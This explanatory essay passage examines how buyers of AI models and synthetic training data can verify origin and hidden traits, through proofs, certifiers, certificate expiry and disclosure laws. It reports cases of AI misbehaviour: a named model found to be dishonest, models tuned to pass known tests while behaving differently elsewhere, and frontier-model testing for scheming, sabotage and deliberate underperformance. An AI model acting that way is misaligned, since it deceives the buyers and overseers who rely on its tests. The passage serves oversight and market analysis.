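| A trait the named model already had | No |
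| Ordinary text with unexpected side effects | No |

Selection alone was enough to pass on a preference for owls in Feng's experiment. Even if the proof covers every output of a run, the supplier could repeat the run with different random seeds and deliver only the version it prefers. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the seed after the supplier has committed to its prompts, much as Liang's auditor chooses the test after the seller has committed to the weights.

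Proof of origin can't rule out traits that nobody knows the source model has. Before Anthropic discovered the dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, a supplier could have given a complete and truthful account of data generated with that model, and the buyer would still have had no warning. Once Anthropic announced the problem, the buyer could have used that record to identify which datasets to re-examine.

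Proof of origin can still reopen a market. In the earlier dataset example, 400 of 1,000 datasets are tainted and clean suppliers leave. Suppose 300 of the 400 are tainted because suppliers secretly altered or replaced the teacher, and 100 because the named model has an unknown trait. If developers buy only datasets with a proof, the 300 are excluded. One in seven of the remaining 700 is tainted, so developers can pay up to 78.6, and a clean supplier earns 18.6 before the cost of the proof. The suppliers of the 100 tainted datasets know no more about the trait than the buyer does, so the remaining problem is shared ignorance rather than adverse selection.

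### Why a seller may hide the origin

A detailed proof can reveal how to reproduce the product. If the teacher is an open-weight model and the buyer can read all the prompts, the buyer can generate similar data itself. A supplier might prove which model it used but keep the prompts secret, but then the buyer can't rule out hidden instructions in them. Or the supplier could show the prompts to a third party that both sides trust.

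Some suppliers can't reveal where their data came from without admitting that they broke another developer's terms. Jang and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported attempts to collect their models' outputs to train competitors. A supplier that collected outputs this way might paraphrase them to hide their source, which would also make it harder for a buyer to identify the model that produced them. The data could still be free of harmful traits.

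Developers who sell models have similar reasons for secrecy. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) notes that they may withhold their training data, apart from any legally required summary, because of copyright liability or competition. Its ancestry tests use the order in which a model saw its training data, and the paper suggests that a developer could disclose the order for only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

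Secrecy among clean suppliers also hurts those who disclose. Suppose that half of the 600 clean suppliers in the example refuse to prove their data's origin, while all 100 suppliers with the unknown trait provide a proof. A quarter of the proven datasets are then tainted, and the highest price falls from 78.6 to 62.5. A clean supplier with a proof earns only 2.5 before paying for the proof. Buyers can't tell the other 300 clean suppliers from the 300 who altered or replaced the teacher. Datasets from these 600 suppliers are worth 25 on average, so the clean suppliers among them can't cover their costs of 60.

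## When can an outside certifier be believed?

A supplier that refuses to show a buyer its prompts may agree to show them to an outsider who reports only a verdict. This keeps the supplier's methods secret, and one examination can serve many buyers. But the certifier is also a seller, and buyers may never find out how good its work was. Whether they should believe the verdict depends mostly on how the certifier makes its money and how the product has changed since the test.

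### Why a certifier may reveal very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that learn a seller's quality and then choose how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

A certifier can profit without telling buyers anything about quality. Suppose datasets are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and sellers have already paid their production costs. A certifier sells a certificate that shows only that the seller bought it. If every seller buys one, a certified dataset is worth 50 on average. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has the worst dataset, and offer nothing. Every seller will therefore pay almost 50 for a certificate,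 and the certifier collects nearly the whole value of the trade.

The certifier would earn much less by reporting each dataset's exact value. Sellers of poor datasets would not pay to have their low quality confirmed, and buyers would offer them the average value of uncertified datasets. The most profitable fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so the certifier would earn an average of 12.5 across all datasets. The empty certificate earns more because sellers buy it to avoid the suspicion that Grossman's silent sellers also faced.

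When some goods are harmful, a certifier has to reveal some information about them. In the earlier dataset example, 40% of datasets are tainted, a random one is worth 40, and suppliers of clean datasets leave because their costs are 60. A certificate that anyone could buy would not bring them back. A certifier that could identify taint perfectly would pass only clean datasets, and the market would reopen. But the certifier could charge the suppliers almost the entire gain of 40 on each sale, leaving them little profit.

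Lizzeri's result also depends on quality being fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier has to reveal information to give sellers a reason to invest in quality. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) finds that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier raises it, but not to the level they would choose if buyers could observe it directly. Made-to-order data is closer to this case, because its suppliers decide how many checks to run.

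A certifier may have reasons other than greed for issuing only a pass/fail label. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two US labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use. Voluntary certifiers have to attract sellers, and a seller who expects a mediocre score may accept a "pass" but refuse an exact grade. Pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep the exact results confidential. A buyer worried about hidden traits may need the test's power and false-alarm rate more than the exact results, because a pass is hard to interpret without those rates.

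### Who pays, and who sees the failures

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Competition may work less well in credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating and can ask several agencies, then publish only the ratings it likes. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models this market and finds that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even if both follow the same rating policy as the single agency.

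Shopping does damage even when every certifier is honest. Suppose certifiers test datasets with a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that their mistakes are independent. Ignoring fees, the dataset example gives these results:

| Certification | Tainted share among datasets sold | Highest price | Clean supplier's profit | Tainted supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier | 12% | 81.5 | 17.5 | 6.3 |
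| Two certifiers, suppliers can hide a failure | 19% | 70.9 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Two certifiers, both results public | 3% | 95.7 | 26.4 | −6.2 |

In the last row, developers buy only datasets that pass both tests. The second certifier helps or hurts clean suppliers depending on whether buyers see the failures.

Certifiers may also inflate their verdicts to win business. Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay a credit rating agency before it offers a rating, and that regulators require disclosure of every rating the agency produces. With upfront payment, the agency earns the same fee whether the rating is good or bad, but a disappointed client can still go elsewhere next year.

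Reputation is the usual answer to that problem. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars have paid little attention to how certification markets operate, and usually assert that the need for repeat business keeps certifiers reliable. This incentive weakens as one client's share of the certifier's profits grows. Suppose a certifier expects future profits of 500 and would lose them all if buyers learned that it had knowingly passed a tainted dataset. If it would lose 10 of the 500 by failing the supplier, any chance of exposure above 2% is enough to keep it honest. If it would lose 300, the chance has to exceed 60%. Few hidden traits are that likely to be traced to a particular dataset, let alone to the certifier that approved it.

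The best evidence that different incentives help comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some measurements. Later they also paid them for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their plants cut pollution.

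The changes came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. AI certifiers could copy most of the package, with developers contributing to a common fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second auditor may miss the same hidden trait in a model as the first, while an inspector at a factory chimney knows which pollutant to measure.

Buyers could also pay certifiers directly, which removes the certifier's temptation to please the seller. But each buyer would rather wait for a competitor to pay, unless the certifier can withhold its report from buyers who haven't paid. When a dataset is sold exclusively, its only buyer has to cover the full cost of certification.

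Another option is to make the certifier liable for its mistakes. If a false pass earns it 10 and developers trace one tainted dataset in 20, liability deters false passes only if the certifier expects to pay more than 200 for each dataset traced. A small testing company might not be able to pay that much, which is the same problem that weakens a small supplier's warranty.

### How a certificate goes out of date

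A certificate describes a product as it was on the day of the test. The seller can change the product afterward, and can learn to pass later tests.

If a certifier publishes its test prompts and uses them every time, a model seller can train its model to behave well on those prompts without changing how it behaves otherwise. A data supplier can run the certifier's trial fine-tune itself and deliver only the tainted batches that pass. In the dataset example, the market stays open only if the test has a power of at least about 54%. If the certifier catches 80% of unprepared tainted suppliers and none of the prepared ones, the market closes again once about a third of tainted suppliers have prepared. The certifier would see only a rising pass rate, which it might mistake for an improvement in the data.

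A certificate can become outdated because AI products change often. The company behind an API can update the model's weights, store them with fewer bits or rewrite the system prompt at any time. If there is a 10% chance of a material change each month, a certificate has a 53% chance of still describing the product after six months and a 28% chance after a year.

A dataset doesn't change after delivery, but the buyer may use it in a way the certifier didn't test. New information can also make an accurate certificate out of date, as when a developer discovers a fault in the model that generated the data.

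A useful certificate should therefore fix the following:

- **The exact product.** For weights or a dataset, this means a hash of the file. For an API, it means a version, a system prompt and the permitted settings, with some way for customers to check that they still apply.
- **The conditions of the test.** A dataset certificate should name the base models and training methods used in the trial, and a model certificate should say what access the tester had.
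- **Secret test items.** The certifier should draw new ones for each examination, after the seller has submitted the product.
- **The number of attempts.** A seller who passes on the fifth try has shown less than one who passes on the first.
- **An end.** The certificate needs an expiry date, a list of changes that cancel it sooner, and a public record of withdrawals.

Keeping test items secret makes the certifier harder to check. The certifier could publish a hash of the items before the test and release the items when it retires them. Outsiders could then judge the test and confirm that nobody had altered the items.

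### What certificates cover in 2026

The best-known AI certificate covers how a company is run. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, including policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor checks whether the company has such a system and follows it. A certified company should be more likely to investigate a suspicious result, but the certificate does not show that anyone has searched a particular model for hidden traits. The company can also release a new model without losing its certificate.

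AIUC-1, the standard of the insurance company AIUC, comes closer to certifying behaviour. It combines a review of a company's controls with test attacks on its AI agent, and requires the company to repeat the tests regularly. The testers look for known failures, such as leaking data, inventing facts or obeying planted instructions, so an agent could pass and still have a backdoor with an unusual trigger. AIUC also arranges insurance for companies that pass. Lenient testing may therefore cost its insurers money, but it also gives AIUC more potential customers.

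Outside examinations of frontier models come closest to a search for hidden traits. Groups such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute have tested some models before release for scheming, sabotage or deliberate underperformance. Their reports describe what they found in one version under limited access and time, and don't certify that the model met a pass mark. Developers have largely decided whom to invite and what to show them. A company that fine-tunes the released model and sells the result can't rely on the report to describe the modified version.

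Certificates of origin, including the attestations and signed records that some sellers can provide, document where a model came from, but even a faithfully documented model can have a trait nobody knows about. None of these schemes certifies how a synthetic dataset will affect a model trained on it. Rough methods for such a certificate exist, since a certifier could run trial fine-tunes on several base models and publish the results. It would have to make clear to buyers that a pass covers only the behaviours it measured.

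### Making sellers disclose

A government can instead require every seller to reveal certain facts. US regulators justified one such rule by citing the lemons problem. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for medical records, was concerned about models that predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate. ONC's *Back to the Future* describes hospitals that discover too late that a model is inaccurate or biased, clinicians who avoid new models because they can't judge them, and the risk that makers of good models will leave the market. It cites the continued use of very simple models, some decades old, as a possible symptom.

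ONC considered certification and compulsory transparency as remedies, and compared compulsory transparency to food labels and used-car history reports. It also recognized that labels have limits. US bank regulators had issued guidance on checking financial models in 2000, and after the 2008 financial crisis they extended it to how banks manage and use the models.

The rule that followed in 2023 requires certified software to support a set of "source attributes", which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine categories, including a model's purpose, its development inputs, outside validation, performance, maintenance, and uses to avoid. A hospital could learn from these whether a model had been developed on patients like its own, but only for traits the developer had measured.

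The rule is still in force in early December 2026, but Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC published a repeal on October 28 that takes effect on December 28. The repeal removes all the source attributes and a requirement to manage the risks of predictive models. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC said when it proposed the change that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the disclosures had helped patients, for instance by leading anyone to remove a deficient algorithm.

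It is reasonable to ask for evidence that a disclosure rule works, but this requirement had been in effect for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it. The lack of published evidence by then is little indication of whether hospitals chose better software. In the earlier experiment with AI lemons, labels improved people's choices without clearly changing how often they delegated, so a regulator who looked only at total use would have missed the benefit.

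The California Attorney General (2026) objected to the repeal in a letter that likened the disclosures to nutrition labels. The Regulatory Review's article proposed keeping them in machine-readable form as one part of continuous monitoring. According to Legal 500, other commenters warned that deregulation would leave healthcare providers to verify for themselves what their software can do and to negotiate to keep functions that certification had required. A large hospital group may manage this, but a small clinic probably lacks the staff and bargaining power.

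California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers a much wider range of AI products but requires less information relevant to hidden traits. Since January 2026, developers that offer generative AI to Californians have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether and why it cleaned or modified them. The developer must also state whether it used synthetic data, but it doesn't have to explain why or name the teacher model.

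The resulting documents can be very general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an OpenAI summary that groups the data for all the company's systems into broad categories such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. A buyer of an OpenAI model can't tell from such a list whether a particular model shares an ancestor with the buyer's own.

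*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AB 2013 as an ingredient label. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that researchers discovered child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could inspect it. The example supports more openness than AB 2013 provides, since the law requires only a description of the data, not access to it.

The law remains in force despite a challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI, which argues that the law compels speech and that competitors could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. A district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case on November 18. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular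 AI.

The European Union requires a more useful disclosure about synthetic data. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must state whether they used AI-generated data, name any models on the market that generated it, and describe in more general terms any other models they used, such as their own unreleased ones. The duty took effect for new models in August 2025, with enforcement scheduled to begin a year later, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. When the summary names the model that generated the data, a buyer can compare that model with its own base model, but can't check what instructions the generating model was given or whether it was secretly fine-tuned.

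These laws mostly apply to companies that offer finished models or software to others. A vendor that sells training data privately to a developer may not have to publish anything, so the developer must obtain the information by contract before it can disclose it accurately.

### The US government as a buyer

A large buyer can write such contracts without waiting for a law, and vendors may then offer the same terms to everyone else. The US government is trying this with political bias, which is often hard to see. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-04 to implement an executive order that requires language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

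OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the system prompt, bias test results, details of training done abroad, and any changes a reseller has made. OMB advises them to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as weights.

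The four compulsory items are mostly documents that a seller writes about its own product. A seller of a model with a concealed political leaning could supply all of them. Bias tests would be more informative, but they are optional and the seller may run them itself. The ban on encoding partisan judgments covers only what developers do "intentionally", so it is unclear how an agency should treat a leaning that a model accidentally picked up from a teacher model. The broader requirement of neutrality might cover it.

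Under OMB memorandum M-26-04, agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) applied it to its own purchasing in May.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, then wrote a standard contract clause, the drafts of which drew strong objections. The March draft banned AI components from outside the US. The June draft dropped this ban but required each model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, over the "unbiased AI" principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will,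 *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

In the final clause, which took effect on October 19, GSA replaced most of that language with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual and objective answers. Honest vendors can accept this more easily, because nobody can guarantee how a model will answer every political question. But careless vendors can too, so a vendor's acceptance reveals less about whether its model is good. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) describes complaints that the clause leaves "ideological content" undefined. Without a definition, a vendor can't test its model against the government's standard before signing.

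The clause's strongest provisions against hidden traits apply after the sale. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend a model at any time. Vendors know they may be tested but not which tests to expect, which makes it harder to prepare. They also have seven days to report any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. This reporting rule covers models that change after passing, but only if the vendor notices the change.

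Many vendors may not notice when a model changes, because they build on someone else's. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that such a contractor may depend on the model's provider to learn of changes, yet remains responsible for reporting them. The contractor's subcontractors can show they are fit to handle government data with attestations, audits or existing certificates. The government may therefore rely on certificates that cover a supplier's security or management but not the model's behaviour.

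The clause also passes its obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this over the summer, saying that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who wrote the model. That makes sense for protecting government records, but a hidden trait comes from whoever trained the model or supplied its training data, and those companies may never handle a government record.
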